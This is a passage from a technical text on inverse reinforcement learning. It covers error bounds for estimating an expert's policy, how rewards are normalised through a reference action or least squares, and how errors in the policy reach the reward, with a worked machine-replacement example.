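v ≤ 2 [ log(1/α) + 2 ] [ K(π̂) + K(π̄) ].

The closer both policies are to the expert's, the less noisy the comparison between them. Writing r for Bτ/N and c for a numerical constant, the basic inequality becomes

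K(π̂) ≤ Δ + c √(r K(π̂)) + c √(r Δ) + c r.

K(π̂) now appears on both sides. Since a product is at most half the sum of the two squares, c √(r K(π̂)) is at most K(π̂)/2 + c² r/2. Subtracting K(π̂)/2 from both sides then bounds K(π̂) by a quantity of order Δ + r.

A constant bound on the variance would have given an error of order √r instead of r. If r is 0.01, √r is 0.1, ten times as large. Near the true policy, K behaves like a squared error, so even at the faster rate, where K is of order 1/N, the errors in the probabilities are of the usual order, 1/√N.

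The theorem describes how the error scales, but its bound can be far larger than the actual error. For the machine with N = 1,000, α = 0.05, δ = 0.05, D = 2, Λ = 1 and τ = 2, B is about 111 and Bτ/N is about 0.22. The bound multiplies this by C, which is in the hundreds if one uses the constants in the proof. Tossing a fair coin in every state gives a K of only 0.184. Under the usual large-sample approximation for maximum likelihood, the expected K of the frequency estimate is the number of free parameters divided by 2N, or 0.001.

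That approximation does not involve the mixing time. Given the machine's state, the owner's choice is independent of earlier periods, so errors in the estimated frequencies do not accumulate as they would in a correlated series. The factor τ in the bound may therefore come partly from the method of proof, at least when the class contains the expert's policy.

### Guarantees for independent trajectories

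Many data sets consist of separate runs, such as taxi trips or patients' treatment histories, and the analyst can treat the runs as independent. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse behaviour cloning with log loss for n such trajectories. The dynamics contribute the same factor to the likelihood under every policy, so fitting the actions also amounts to maximum likelihood for whole trajectories. If the class is finite and contains the expert's policy, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

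H² ≤ 2 log(number of policies/δ) / n.

Here H² is the squared Hellinger distance between the trajectory distributions under π̂ and π*. It is the sum of (√p − √q)² over all trajectories, where p and q are a trajectory's probabilities under the two policies.

This bound contains no mixing time, no explicit dependence on trajectory length and no error floor. For infinite classes, Foster and colleagues replace the number of policies with a covering number based on log-ratios and add a term for the error of the best policy in the class. They prefer Hellinger distance to KL divergence because it allows a guarantee even though log loss is unbounded.

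That advantage is also a weakness for reward estimation, because a small Hellinger distance does not by itself guarantee an accurate logarithm of the policy. If an estimate gives zero probability to replacing a good machine, its squared Hellinger distance from the owner's policy in that state is only 0.103, but its log-policy reward for replacement is minus infinity. A small Hellinger distance can be enough for imitation, where an agent that never takes a rare action may lose little.

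Tiapkin and colleagues bound the KL divergence between the expert's policy and the estimate. They allow the policy to differ at each of H steps and sum the expected KL divergence over the steps. With N independent trajectories, m states and k actions, the total is at most of order mkH/N, and they prove a matching lower bound, both up to logarithmic factors. If the logarithm of each action's probability is linear in d known features, apart from a normalising term, d replaces mk in the main term.

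Their proof also bounds the variance by the KL divergence and solves the resulting quadratic inequality. It does not require the expert's action probabilities to stay above a floor, so the result covers experts who never take some actions. It compares the estimate with a smoothed version of the expert, who chooses at random with a small probability k/(N + k). The estimate's floor, 1/(N + k), falls as data accumulate. Smoothing adds an error of order k/N per step, and the falling floor adds only logarithmic factors, so neither changes the rate in N.

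The two KL bounds differ in how data are counted. In the setting of Tiapkin and colleagues, each trajectory supplies one observation for each step's table, so the average error per step is of order mk/N with N trajectories. Belomestny and colleagues assume a single policy for all periods, so every period of one long log contributes to the same estimate. The dependence between periods loosens their bound through τ.

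### Accuracy is not enough

Predicting an action from a state is a classification problem, and classification software often reports accuracy, the share of cases in which the action with the highest estimated probability occurred. Accuracy is a poor measure of an estimated policy because it depends only on which action has the highest estimated probability. The table compares three estimates for the machine's owner.

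| Estimated probability of replacement, good / worn | Accuracy | Expected log loss | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 / 0.4 (the owner's policy) | 74.1% | 0.509 | 0 |
| 0.259 / 0.259 | 74.1% | 0.572 | 0.063 |
| 0.01 / 0.01 | 74.1% | 1.199 | 0.690 |

All three predict that the owner will keep the machine in either state, so they are equally accurate. No classifier could be more accurate, because keeping is the more likely action in both states. But the estimate of 0.01 implies that keeping is worth log 99 = 4.60 more than replacing in both states, while the true differences are 2.20 for a good machine and 0.41 for a worn one. A reward built on this estimate would not reflect the owner's greater willingness to replace worn machines, which is the main information in the log.

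The probabilities therefore have to be calibrated: among cases with an estimated probability of 0.1, the action should occur about a tenth of the time. Calibration alone is not enough, because the estimate of 0.259 is perfectly calibrated, being equal to the overall share of periods with a replacement, but ignores the state. Log loss penalises both miscalibration and ignoring the state, so an analyst can compare candidate estimates by their average log loss on data kept out of the fitting. The expert's entropy is unknown, but it cancels when one estimate's average loss is subtracted from another's, so the result estimates their difference in K.

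Log loss can also help when the aim is only to imitate the expert. For experts who always choose the same action in a given state, Foster and colleagues find that training with log loss instead of a count of wrong predictions improves the guarantee on lost return by a factor on the order of the trajectory length.

### Estimators in practice

Any method that returns a probability for each action can serve as the first stage. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* lists probabilistic classifiers, behaviour cloning and other inverse reinforcement learning methods, including adversarial ones. An adversarial method trains a policy together with a second model, which is trained to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the expert's. The analyst can keep the policy and discard the reward learned with it, so errors in that reward matter only if they make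 the policy less accurate.

The paper compares behaviour cloning with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning on simulated data with five actions, a five-dimensional state and 1,000 training trajectories of ten steps each. Behaviour cloning used a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units. The adversarial method started from a cloned policy and made 80 adversarial updates. Over 100 repetitions, average log loss on new data was 1.546 for behaviour cloning and 1.608 for the adversarial policy, a difference in K of about 0.06.

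Choosing uniformly at random among five actions would give log 5 = 1.609, so by this measure the adversarial policy was hardly better than a uniform guess. With the same neural-network second stage, behaviour cloning led to a mean squared error of 0.37 in the reward, compared with 0.63 for the adversarial method, and the whole procedure took less than a fifth of the time. But when boosted decision trees replaced the neural network, the reward error was 1.07 with either policy. The better first stage therefore helped only when the second stage was accurate enough. The comparison covers one simulated environment and one adversarial method, but it gives no reason to prefer the adversarial method when the expert's recorded actions are available.

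These experiments also needed a floor. The researchers limited all estimated probabilities to the range from 0.01 to 0.99 and then rescaled them to sum to one. Belomestny and colleagues build the floor into the network instead. They shift its outputs in each state so that the smallest is zero, cap them at a number Γ, and apply the softmax formula with temperature λ. With k actions, no probability can then fall below

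1 / (1 + (k − 1) exp(Γ/λ)).

Choosing a floor therefore means assuming that the values of any two actions in the same state differ by at most Γ. For the machine, with λ = 1, the largest difference is 2.197. Setting Γ = 3 would allow for this difference and give a floor of 0.047, whereas Γ = 1 would force the estimated probability of replacing a good machine to be at least 0.27.

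## Second stage by fixing a reference reward

An estimate of the expert's policy leaves one unknown number per state, the value f(s). Knowing the reward for one action in every state gives one equation for each unknown. Economists have long used inaction as the reference action. For example, an airline that stays out of a market earns nothing there. The log then determines the reward for every other action.

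### From log-odds to rewards

The calculation starts from Hotz and Miller's inversion, which turns choice probabilities into differences in value. With a° for the reference action,

λ log [ π*(a|s) / π*(a°|s) ] = Q*(s,a) − Q*(s,a°).

The left side is λ times the log-odds of a against a°. The policy therefore gives the value of every action relative to the reference action, and only Q*(s,a°) is still unknown. Kang shows how to compute it from the known reward, in a proof that goes back to the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar (2002).

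Let g(s) be the known reward for a° in state s. The Bellman equation for the reference action is

Q*(s,a°) = g(s) + γ E[V*(s′) | s,a°].

The softmax identity also gives V*(s) = Q*(s,a°) − λ log π*(a°|s). Combining the two yields

V*(s) = g(s) − λ log π*(a°|s) + γ E[V*(s′) | s,a°].

The log-sum-exp has disappeared, which leaves a linear equation in V*. Like the soft Bellman equation, it has one bounded solution. Once V* is known, the log-odds give every Q*(s,a), and the reward is

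R(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − γ E[V*(s′) | s,a].

The term −λ log π*(a°|s) measures how much value the expert loses in state s by having to take the reference action now instead of choosing freely. The loss is large where the expert rarely takes that action, since the alternatives must then be much better. The linear equation adds up these losses and g along an imaginary run in which the expert always takes the reference action. The reference action can differ between states, but the expert must take it with positive probability in every state.

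### A known average reward

Sometimes the analyst does not know the reward for any single action but does know an average. Let μ(a|s) be a reference distribution over actions, which the analyst chooses, and suppose that

Σₐ μ(a|s) R(s,a) = g(s) in every state.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* and *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* both use this condition, which they call an affine normalisation. If μ puts all its probability on a°, the condition reduces to a known reward for the reference action. If μ gives every action the same probability and g is zero, the rewards in each state sum to zero.

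The condition again determines f. Write u(s,a) for the log-policy reward λ log π*(a|s), and (μQ)(s) for the average of Q(s,a) over actions drawn from μ. Averaging the compatible reward R_f over μ and setting the result equal to g gives

f(s) = g(s) − (μu)(s) + γ E_μ[f(s′) | s],

where E_μ means that μ selects the action. So −f(s) is the expected discounted sum of u − g along a run that starts in s and follows μ. The corresponding action values satisfy

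Q(s,a) = u(s,a) − g(s) + γ E[(μQ)(s′) | s,a],

or Q = u − g + γPμQ for short. Substituting f = −μQ into the formula for R_f then gives

R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − (μQ)(s) + g(s).

The second stage is thus ordinary policy evaluation, which means computing the value of a fixed policy under a known reward. The fixed policy is μ, and u − g takes the place of the reward. There is no maximisation, so with finitely many states the analyst only has to solve a set of linear equations. With continuous states, the analyst can use existing methods for evaluating policies from logged data, such as fitted Q-evaluation, which replaces the exact solution with repeated regressions.

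The Q in this recipe differs from the expert's Q* because it belongs to an artificial problem whose reward is a log-probability and whose policy may be one that nobody follows. To change the normalisation, an analyst can keep the estimated policy and solve the linear equation again with another μ or g.

For the machine, suppose that replacing earns zero, so that μ always replaces and g = 0. Replacement leads to a good machine from either state. The values of always replacing are therefore

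- (μQ)(good) = log 0.1 + 0.9 (μQ)(good), so (μQ)(good) = −2.303/0.1 = −23.03
- (μQ)(worn) = log 0.4 + 0.9 × (−23.03) = −21.64

Keeping the machine once and replacing it in every later period is worth

- Q(good, keep) = log 0.9 + 0.45 × (−23.03 − 21.64) = −20.20
- Q(worn, keep) = log 0.6 + 0.9 × (−21.64) = −19.99

Subtracting μQ before rounding gives rewards of 2.82 for keeping a good machine and 1.65 for keeping a worn one. These match the rewards found earlier by solving for f directly.

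We can check the rewards with the soft Bellman equation. The soft values should be −μQ, which is 23.03 for a good machine and 21.64 for a worn one. With these values and rewards, Q* is 22.92 for keeping a good machine and 0.9 × 23.03 = 20.72 for replacing it. Their log-sum-exp is 23.03, as required, and the probability of replacement is exp(20.72 − 23.03) = 0.1. For a worn machine, Q* is 21.13 for keeping and 20.72 for replacing, so the log-sum-exp is 21.64 and the probability of replacement is 0.4.

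### DeepPQR and GenPQR

Geng, Nassif and colleagues (2020), in *Deep PQR*, carried out the reference-action method with neural networks. The initials stand for policy, Q-function and reward, which their method estimates in that order:

1. It fits the policy by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning and discards the reward that comes with it.
2. It selects the periods in which the expert took the reference action. On these it trains a network h(s) to predict g(s) + γ[h(s′) − λ log π̂(a°|s′)], and repeats the training with the updated h on the right-hand side. The result estimates Q*(s,a°), and adding the log-odds gives Q* for the other actions.
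3. It trains another network, on all periods, to predict the next state's value from the present state and action. The reward is Q* minus γ times this prediction.

Geng and colleagues proved that the method recovers the true reward if the policy and dynamics are exact and the reference reward is correct. They applied it to the decisions of 11 US airlines about which of 1,770 city-pair routes to enter, setting the reward for staying out to zero. The five most rewarding routes for American Airlines all involved Dallas, its largest hub. When Geng and colleagues raised the number of non-stop competitors on each route from five to nine, the model predicted less entry by most airlines but more by American Airlines, which they attributed to factors missing from the data.

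GenPQR, the method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, generalises DeepPQR to any μ and g. It also removes the regression in step 3, which DeepPQR needs because h depends only on the state and so contains no information about where the other actions lead. GenPQR's Q also depends on the action and already includes the expected value of the next state, so subtracting μQ and adding g is enough to obtain the reward.

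Step 2 of DeepPQR trains only on transitions where the expert took the reference action, so it has little data when that action is rare. In a log of a thousand machine periods, it would have only about 47 transitions for learning the value of replacing a good machine. With continuous actions, the expert may never take exactly the reference action, which would leave step 2 with no training data. GenPQR fits Q to every transition, and a continuous-action version replaces the sums over actions with integrals.

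This advantage requires a regression method that generalises across actions. With a table that has a separate entry for each state and action, GenPQR's estimate of μQ would also depend only on the reference-action transitions, and the two methods would give the same reward. GenPQR's error bound also gets worse as the reference action becomes rarer.

### Simulation results

The GenPQR experiments use the same simulated environment, adapted from Geng and colleagues, as the comparison of policy estimates in the last section. The discount factor is 0.9, and the reference action's true reward is zero. Each result is again an average over 100 repetitions. In the first comparison, both methods used the same policy estimate from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, so only the second stage differed.

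| Training trajectories | Transitions with the reference action | DeepPQR, mean squared error | GenPQR, mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 311 (16%) | 2.60 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 1,559 (16%) | 1.48 | 0.76 |
| 2,500 | 6,280 (25%) | 0.70 | 0.60 |

DeepPQR's error fell steeply as the number of reference-action transitions increased, and the gap in error between the two estimates nearly closed. In the last row, the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap, and both estimates have a correlation of 0.73 with the true reward.

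The next experiment kept 2,500 trajectories and raised the number of actions from 5 to 40. This spread the expert's choices over more actions, so the number of reference-action transitions fell from about 6,400 to 800. With 40 actions, DeepPQR's error was above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5 whether the policy came from behaviour cloning or from the adversarial method. This is the clearest evidence that sharing information across actions helps, but the simulated reward varies smoothly with the action's number, and a network can share less information between actions that have little in common.

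A further experiment replaced the assumption about the reference action with data on outcomes. It used 20 actions and two independent samples. The first had 2,500 trajectories of states and actions, and the second recorded states and noisy rewards, but not actions, for an expert following the same policy. The normalisation needs both samples. The first gives the policy π*, used as μ, and the second gives the average reward in each state, used as g.

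| Method | Outcome trajectories | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPQR, reference action | none | 2.253 |
| GenPQR, reference action | none | 0.443 |
| GenPQR, observed outcomes | 100 | 0.452 |
| GenPQR, observed outcomes | 500 | 0.259 |
| GenPQR, observed outcomes | 5,000 | 0.210 |
| GenPQR, true policy and true average rewards | none | 0.097 |

With 100 outcome trajectories, the error was about the same as when the reference reward was known. With 5,000 it was half that, and most of the reduction came from the first 500. At 5,000, the mean squared error in the estimated average rewards was only about 0.013, so most of the remaining gap to the last row probably comes from the policy estimate, which more outcome data would not improve.

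The methods that used observed outcomes had more information than the others, so the experiment measures how much the extra data helps. It does not test what happens when the reference reward is wrong, because the reference action's true reward was exactly zero in these simulations too.

### Choosing a normalisation

The natural choice is an outside option whose reward is known independently of the log, such as not buying or not entering a market. Even these rewards can be doubtful. In the airline study, the state includes whether the airline already flies the route. If it does, staying out means withdrawing, which may cost something or free an aircraft for use elsewhere.

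Requiring the rewards in each state to sum to zero avoids singling out an action, but it is harder to justify. In the machine example, this condition gives rewards of 1.24 for keeping a good machine and −1.24 for replacing it, and 0.49 and −0.49 for a worn one. Replacing a good machine would therefore cost about two and a half times as much as replacing a worn one, even if all new machines have the same price. The condition also rules out states in which every action has a negative reward.

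An analyst who observes outcomes can avoid such an assumption. Suppose the machine owner's accounts show average rewards of 2.54 in good periods and 0.99 in worn periods, but not what the owner did in each period. Setting μ to the owner's policy and g to these averages gives rewards of 2.82 and 1.65 for keeping the machine and zero for replacing it. The zero is now a result instead of an assumption. An analyst may instead know the long-run value h(s) of following some policy μ, for example from records of patients' outcomes under standard medical care, and can then set g(s) = h(s) − γ E_μ[h(s′) | s].

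Measuring outcomes in money requires a value for the temperature λ, because u and g must have the same units. Geng and colleagues show that the estimated reward is proportional to λ when the reference reward is zero, so one known average reward fixes the scale. If replacing the machine earns zero, its average reward with λ = 1 is 1.72 per period. If the accounts showed an average of £172, measured on the same basis, λ would be £100.

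The main objection to fixing a reference action's reward at zero is that its true reward may not be zero. Kang calls the zero a normalisation and not a restriction, since it does not limit the preferences that the model can represent. This is correct about behaviour, but it also means that the log cannot show that the zero is wrong. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018) notes that data cannot refute the zero without further restrictions, but that the zero may affect counterfactual predictions.

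A false zero does little harm if the true reference reward is the same in every state. If replacing the machine always costs c, the reward calculated with a zero is too high by c for every action in every state, and all comparisons between actions remain correct. The trouble starts when the reference reward varies with the state. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) works through the case of farmers who plant either corn or soybeans each year. If the analyst sets the payoff of soybeans to zero, the estimated payoff of corn equals

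(corn payoff − soybean payoff) − γΔ,

where Δ is the expected change in next year's soybean payoff from planting soybeans instead of corn this year. If soybeans do worse on land that grew soybeans the year before, Δ is negative and the estimate overstates the immediate advantage of corn.

The machine example has the same structure. Suppose that a good machine has a trade-in value of 1 and a worn one has none, so replacing earns 1 in the good state and 0 in the worn state. Under the compatible reward with these values, the immediate reward for keeping exceeds that for replacing by 3.27 in the good state and 2.55 in the worn state. An analyst who assumes that replacing earns 0 in both states finds differences of 2.82 and 1.65. These are too low by 0.45 and 0.90, which is 0.9 times the expected gain in next period's trade-in value from replacing now. That gain is 0.5 for a good machine and 1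 for a worn one.

Geng and colleagues used a simulation to test DeepPQR when its assumption about the reference reward is false. They made the true reward depend only on the state, so no action had zero reward in every state, and gave DeepPQR a randomly chosen reference action. An adversarial method that assumes a state-only reward recovered the reward more accurately than DeepPQR. Each method did well when its assumption held, so the choice between them depends on what the analyst knows about the expert's situation.

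One reply is that many questions do not require the true reward. For example, wrongly setting the reference reward to zero does not distort the estimated gain from switching maintenance rules, as long as the dynamics and discount factor stay the same. *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (2026) recommends posing counterfactual questions in terms of observable quantities, such as choice probabilities or market shares, which do not depend on the normalisation.

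The paper also warns against reporting welfare changes as percentages, which depend on where zero is set, as they do for temperature. Replacing the machine whenever it is worn, instead of never replacing it, raises welfare by 0.98 under every compatible reward. If the reward for replacing is fixed at zero, never replacing has a value of 16.53, so the gain is 6 per cent. If the reward for keeping is fixed at zero instead, never replacing has a value of zero and the percentage is undefined.

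## Second stage by least squares

An analyst who knows neither the reward for a reference action nor an average reward in each state can still select a compatible reward by a mathematical criterion. Belomestny and colleagues select the smallest one. Their least-squares reward is the function R_f that minimises

E[R_f(s,a)²],

where the state and action follow the expert's stationary distribution ρ*. The normalisation in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* supplies the missing equations, one per state, from outside knowledge. Least squares derives the same number of equations from the expert's policy and dynamics.

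### The reward as a residual

Let u again be the log-policy reward, and let M map a function f to its shaping term Mf = f − γPf, where Pf is the expected value of f at the next state. The compatible rewards are then u + Mf. We write ‖R‖ for the root mean square of a function R under ρ*, and call two functions orthogonal if their product has mean zero under ρ*.

The shaping terms form a linear space, the range of M. Making u + Mf as small as possible means finding the shaping term −Mf that lies closest to u. This is a regression in which u is the dependent variable and the shaping terms are the regressors. The fitted value is the orthogonal projection of u on the range of M, written Πu, and the least-squares reward is the residual:

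R_LS = u − Πu.

Like any regression residual, it is orthogonal to every regressor, so

E[R_LS · Mg] = 0 for every function g of the state.

Every other compatible reward equals R_LS + Mh for some function h. Orthogonality removes the cross term when we square this, which leaves

‖R_LS + Mh‖² = ‖R_LS‖² + ‖Mh‖².

No compatible reward is therefore smaller than R_LS, and another could be equally small only if Mh = 0. To exclude this, we can use the lower bound stated earlier for the difference between two compatible rewards:

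‖Mh‖ ≥ (1 − γ) ‖h‖.

By the triangle inequality, ‖Mh‖ is at least ‖h‖ − γ‖Ph‖. The square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares, so ‖Ph‖² is at most E[h(s′)²]. Because ρ* is stationary, a next state s′ reached from a state and action drawn from ρ* has the same distribution as the current state, so E[h(s′)²] = ‖h‖². Therefore ‖Ph‖ ≤ ‖h‖, which proves the inequality. If Mh = 0, then h is zero in every state that the expert visits in the long run, so both the least-squares reward and its function f are unique there.

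### The machine's least-squares reward

For the machine, orthogonality has to hold for only two functions g, one for each state. Setting g to 1 in the good state and 0 in the worn state gives the first equation below, and the reverse gives the second. Both are multiplied by 17 to clear the fractions in ρ*:

- 3.96 R(good, keep) + 0.08 R(good, replace) − 3.24 R(worn, replace) = 0
- −3.24 R(good, keep) + 0.54 R(worn, keep) + 3.60 R(worn, replace) = 0

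The coefficient 3.96, for example, is 7.2 × 0.55, where 7.2/17 is the share of periods in which the owner keeps a good machine and 0.55 is the coefficient of f(good) in that reward. Substituting the four reward equations from the discussion of compatible rewards gives the normal equations for f:

- 5.102 f(good) − 5.022 f(worn) = −2.367
- −5.022 f(good) + 5.112 f(worn) = 3.233

Their solution is f(good) = 4.80 and f(worn) = 5.35. Before rounding f, the rewards are

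- 0.128 for keeping a good machine
- −1.822 for replacing a good machine
- 0.024 for keeping a worn machine
- 0.112 for replacing a worn machine.

These rewards, weighted by the long-run shares of the four pairs, add up to 0.054 − 0.086 + 0.008 + 0.024 = 0. This weighted mean is zero in every problem because a constant reward is a shaping term. If g equals 1 in every state, then Mg = 1 − γ, and orthogonality requires (1 − γ) E[R_LS] = 0.

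| Compatible reward | Mean under ρ* | Mean square under ρ* |
|---|---|---|
| log-policy reward | −0.51 | 0.515 |
| replacing earns zero | 1.72 | 4.239 |
| keeping earns zero | −0.03 | 0.178 |
| least squares | 0 | 0.166 |

The least-squares reward is close to the one under which keeping the machine earns zero. The owner keeps the machine in 74 per cent of periods, so a large reward for keeping would add a lot to the mean square. A large reward adds least at the rarest pair, replacement of a good machine, which occurs in fewer than 5 per cent of periods.

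### Smallest is not truest

Least squares needs no reference action and no data on outcomes, and it gives statisticians a single, well-defined target. But a reward's small mean square is not evidence that the expert has that reward, since every compatible reward fits the log equally well.

In the machine example, the result is hard to believe. The function f gives a worn machine a higher value than a good one. The owner's average reward is −0.067 in good periods and 0.059 in worn periods, so wear appears slightly profitable. An analyst would get the same reward from the normalisation with a known average by using the owner's policy as μ and these two figures as g, but few people familiar with machines would choose those figures.

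The equation for ‖R_LS + Mh‖² also gives the distance from R_LS to the true reward, if we know the true reward's norm. Suppose that replacing earns zero in both states. The squared distance is then 4.239 − 0.166 = 4.073, a root-mean-square difference of 2.02. Part of this is the missing mean of 1.72, which doesn't affect comparisons between actions. After correcting for the mean, a root-mean-square difference of 1.06 remains. Neither part affects comparisons between fixed policies under the same dynamics and discount factor.

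The selected reward depends on the weights as well as the criterion. With equal weights on the four pairs instead of ρ*, least squares would give 0.43 for keeping a worn machine and 0.27 for replacing it, which reverses their order. Belomestny and colleagues initially let the analyst choose the weights, but their revised definition uses ρ*. This choice lets us use the inequality with 1 − γ and measures errors where the expert spends time. It also makes the selected reward depend on the expert's habits.

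The expert's dynamics have a similar effect. Suppose a second owner has the same true reward as the first: 2.82 for keeping a good machine, 1.65 for keeping a worn one and zero for replacing either. The second owner's good machines, when kept, wear out with probability 1/4 instead of 1/2. Solving the soft Bellman equation gives replacement probabilities of 0.082 for a good machine and 0.489 for a worn one.

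| Least-squares reward | Keep good | Replace good | Keep worn | Replace worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wears out with probability 1/2 | 0.13 | −1.82 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| wears out with probability 1/4 | 0.20 | −2.11 | −0.22 | 0.20 |

An analyst comparing the two rows might conclude that the second owner dislikes running worn machines more than the first does, although their preferences are identical. Setting the reward for replacement to zero would recover the same reward for both owners, because the true reward for replacement is zero in this example.

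### The same idea in reward comparison

The idea of choosing the smallest reward in a class came from the different problem of measuring how much two rewards differ. Shaping terms can be kept from affecting the result by replacing each reward with a standard representative of its class before measuring the distance.

Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, derived such a representative from an analogy with vector calculus, in which a shaping term corresponds to the gradient of a potential. They showed that every reward splits uniquely into a shaping term and an orthogonal remainder, which is the smallest reward in its class. They call the remainder divergence-free because the reward flowing out of each state equals γ times the reward flowing in. The machine's least-squares reward also has this property. Worn periods contribute 0.0314 to the average reward, which is 0.9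 times the 0.0349 from periods that lead to a worn machine. Jenner and colleagues also proved that taking the remainder never increases the distance between two rewards, a property of projections that helps control the effect of errors in the policy.

Their construction differs from least squares when the next state is random. Their rewards may depend on the next state, so they add f(s) − γf(s′) itself to the reward, rather than its expectation over s′. Even with weights that match the long-run frequency of each transition, the mean square then also includes γ² times the average variance of f(s′) given the present state and action. This term favours functions f that vary less between possible next states. For the machine, it would change f from (4.80, 5.35) to (4.87, 5.29). Their theory also leaves the choice of weights open, so for infinite state spaces it needs an extra condition to ensure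 a smallest reward exists, roughly that the process can stay near any state. With ρ* as the weights, stationarity makes that condition unnecessary.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, also treat two rewards as equivalent if they have the same expected value for each state and action. This removes the extra variance term, and with weights given by the expert's transitions, the smallest reward in each class of equivalent rewards is the least-squares reward. They prove that each class has a unique smallest reward under every weighted root-mean-square norm, but under other measures of size a smallest reward may not exist or may not be unique.

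Their method also works with other representatives. One subtracts the value function V^μ of a fixed policy μ from the reward and adds γ times its expected value at the next state. The result averages to zero under μ in every state, so this is the normalisation of the last section with g = 0. Skalse and colleagues compared 223 distance measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and four actions. They tested how well each distance predicted the loss from optimising one reward when the other was the true one. With the usual root-mean-square norms, the correlation was 0.856 for the representative based on V^μ, against 0.778 and 0.782 for two earlier methods. Eight of the ten best measures used this representative, and the other two used a close variant. A simplified smallest-reward representative, which removed shaping but did not average over next states, was not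 among the ten. The experiment did not include the full version, for which their theory gives tighter bounds on the loss.

Skalse and colleagues do not consider dependence on the dynamics a serious limitation, since an analyst can use the dynamics of whichever environment matters for the comparison. That is reasonable when both rewards come from the same environment, but it does not help with the two machine owners above, whose least-squares rewards come from different ones.

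The reward can also be chosen by criteria other than size. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) searches the same shaping class for a reward that people can understand more easily, and notes that any differentiable cost function can guide the search. In the machine example, minimising the mean absolute reward instead of the mean square gives a reward of zero for keeping a good machine or replacing a worn one, −0.10 for keeping a worn machine and −1.95 for replacing a good one.

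### Staying close to chosen features

Belomestny and colleagues describe a variant that uses outside knowledge about the form of the reward. The analyst chooses features ψ₁, …, ψ_d, which are functions of the state and action that might plausibly matter to the expert, and minimises

E[ (R_f(s,a) − c₁ψ₁(s,a) − … − c_dψ_d(s,a))² ]

over both f and the coefficients c. This selects the compatible reward closest to the span of the features, the set of all their weighted sums. The problem is still a regression of u, now on shaping terms and features together. Without any features, it reduces to the least-squares reward.

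In the machine example, one feature could equal 1 when the owner replaces the machine, and another when the owner keeps a worn one. Their coefficients are minus the price of a new machine and minus the extra cost of running a worn one. The fit is exact, with a price of 2.82 and an extra running cost of 1.17. For every state and action, the resulting reward is 2.82 lower than the reward that assigns zero to replacement. A good machine is now worth more than a worn one, with f(good) = −5.18 and f(worn) = −6.57.

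Together with the shaping terms, the two features here would fit any policy of the owner exactly, so an exact fit does not confirm the choice of features. The reward has four dimensions, and the shaping terms account for two of them and the features for the other two. With n states and k actions, n(k − 1) features are enough to fit any policy exactly if no combination of them is a shaping term.

With only the replacement feature, the analyst can test whether the price of a new machine is the owner's only concern. The closest compatible reward is then 0.21 for keeping a good machine, −2.05 for replacing it, −0.28 for keeping a worn one and −0.80 for replacing it. The closest reward in the span is −1.03 for every replacement, and the root-mean-square gap between the two rewards is 0.32. The gap would be zero if price were the only concern. The analyst has to distinguish the two rewards, since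 only the compatible one explains the owner's policy exactly.

The solution is unique if the features are linearly independent and their span contains no nonzero shaping term. If the span did contain one, the analyst could add it to both R_f and the weighted sum without changing the gap. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that the same condition identifies the true reward when that reward lies in the span. If the expert also faces safety constraints, the span must also contain no nonzero combination of shaping terms and constraint terms.

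A constant feature, which regression software often adds automatically, always violates the condition because constants are shaping terms. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) similarly finds that when several experts share a reward and the features can reproduce a constant, the reward is identifiable only up to a constant. The analyst can leave the constant out, as in the machine example, where this amounts to assuming that keeping a good machine earns zero.

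## How an error in the policy reaches the reward

If the analyst knows the dynamics exactly, the second stage is a fixed calculation, so any error in the reward comes from error in the estimated policy. The second stage first takes the logarithm of the policy, which magnifies errors in small probabilities. The Bellman step then combines the log-probabilities of different states and actions, and how much it magnifies the error depends on the normalisation.

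As before, u is the log-policy reward λ log π*(a|s). Let û be its estimate, λ log π̂(a|s), and let d = û − u be the log-policy error.

### The logarithm

Suppose that the expert visits a state n times and takes some action there with probability p. The observed frequency p̂ has variance p(1 − p)/n. The logarithm has slope 1/p at p, so log p̂ is approximately log p + (p̂ − p)/p, and

variance of log p̂ ≈ (1 − p)/(np).

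For a rare action, the variance of log p̂ is about one divided by the expected number of times the action appears in the data. With n = 1,000, the standard deviation of log p̂ is 0.09 at p = 0.1 and 0.31 at p = 0.01. The standard deviation of p̂ itself is smaller for the rarer action, at 0.003 against 0.009, but taking the logarithm divides the error by roughly p, which makes the rarer action's error the larger of the two. The approximation fails when the expected count is so small that the data may not contain the action at all.

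The average error is much less sensitive to rare actions. If we weight each action's variance by the expert's probability of taking it, p cancels, and the sum over k actions is (k − 1)/n. For the machine, with 1,000 visits to each state, the root-mean-square error in log π̂ is therefore about 0.03 in both states, even though the owner replaces only a tenth of good machines.

A policy estimated by a neural network is not a table of frequencies, so it needs a more general argument. The first stage controls K(π̂), the expected KL divergence from the expert's policy to the estimate. Belomestny and colleagues convert this into a bound on the squared logarithm. If π̂ gives every action at least probability α, then

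E[ (log(π*(a|s)/π̂(a|s)))² ] ≤ [ log(1/α) + 2 ] K(π̂).

To prove this, fix a state and write x for log(π*(a|s)/π̂(a|s)). Every real x satisfies

x² ≤ [ max(x, 0) + 2 ] [ x − 1 + exp(−x) ].

For x ≤ 0, the inequality becomes exp(−x) ≥ 1 − x + x²/2. This holds because the right side is the first three terms of the series for exp(−x), which has no negative terms when x ≤ 0. For x > 0, the right side minus the left is x − 2 + (x + 2) exp(−x). This difference is zero at x = 0 and never decreases, because its derivative, 1 − (1 + x) exp(−x), is never negative.

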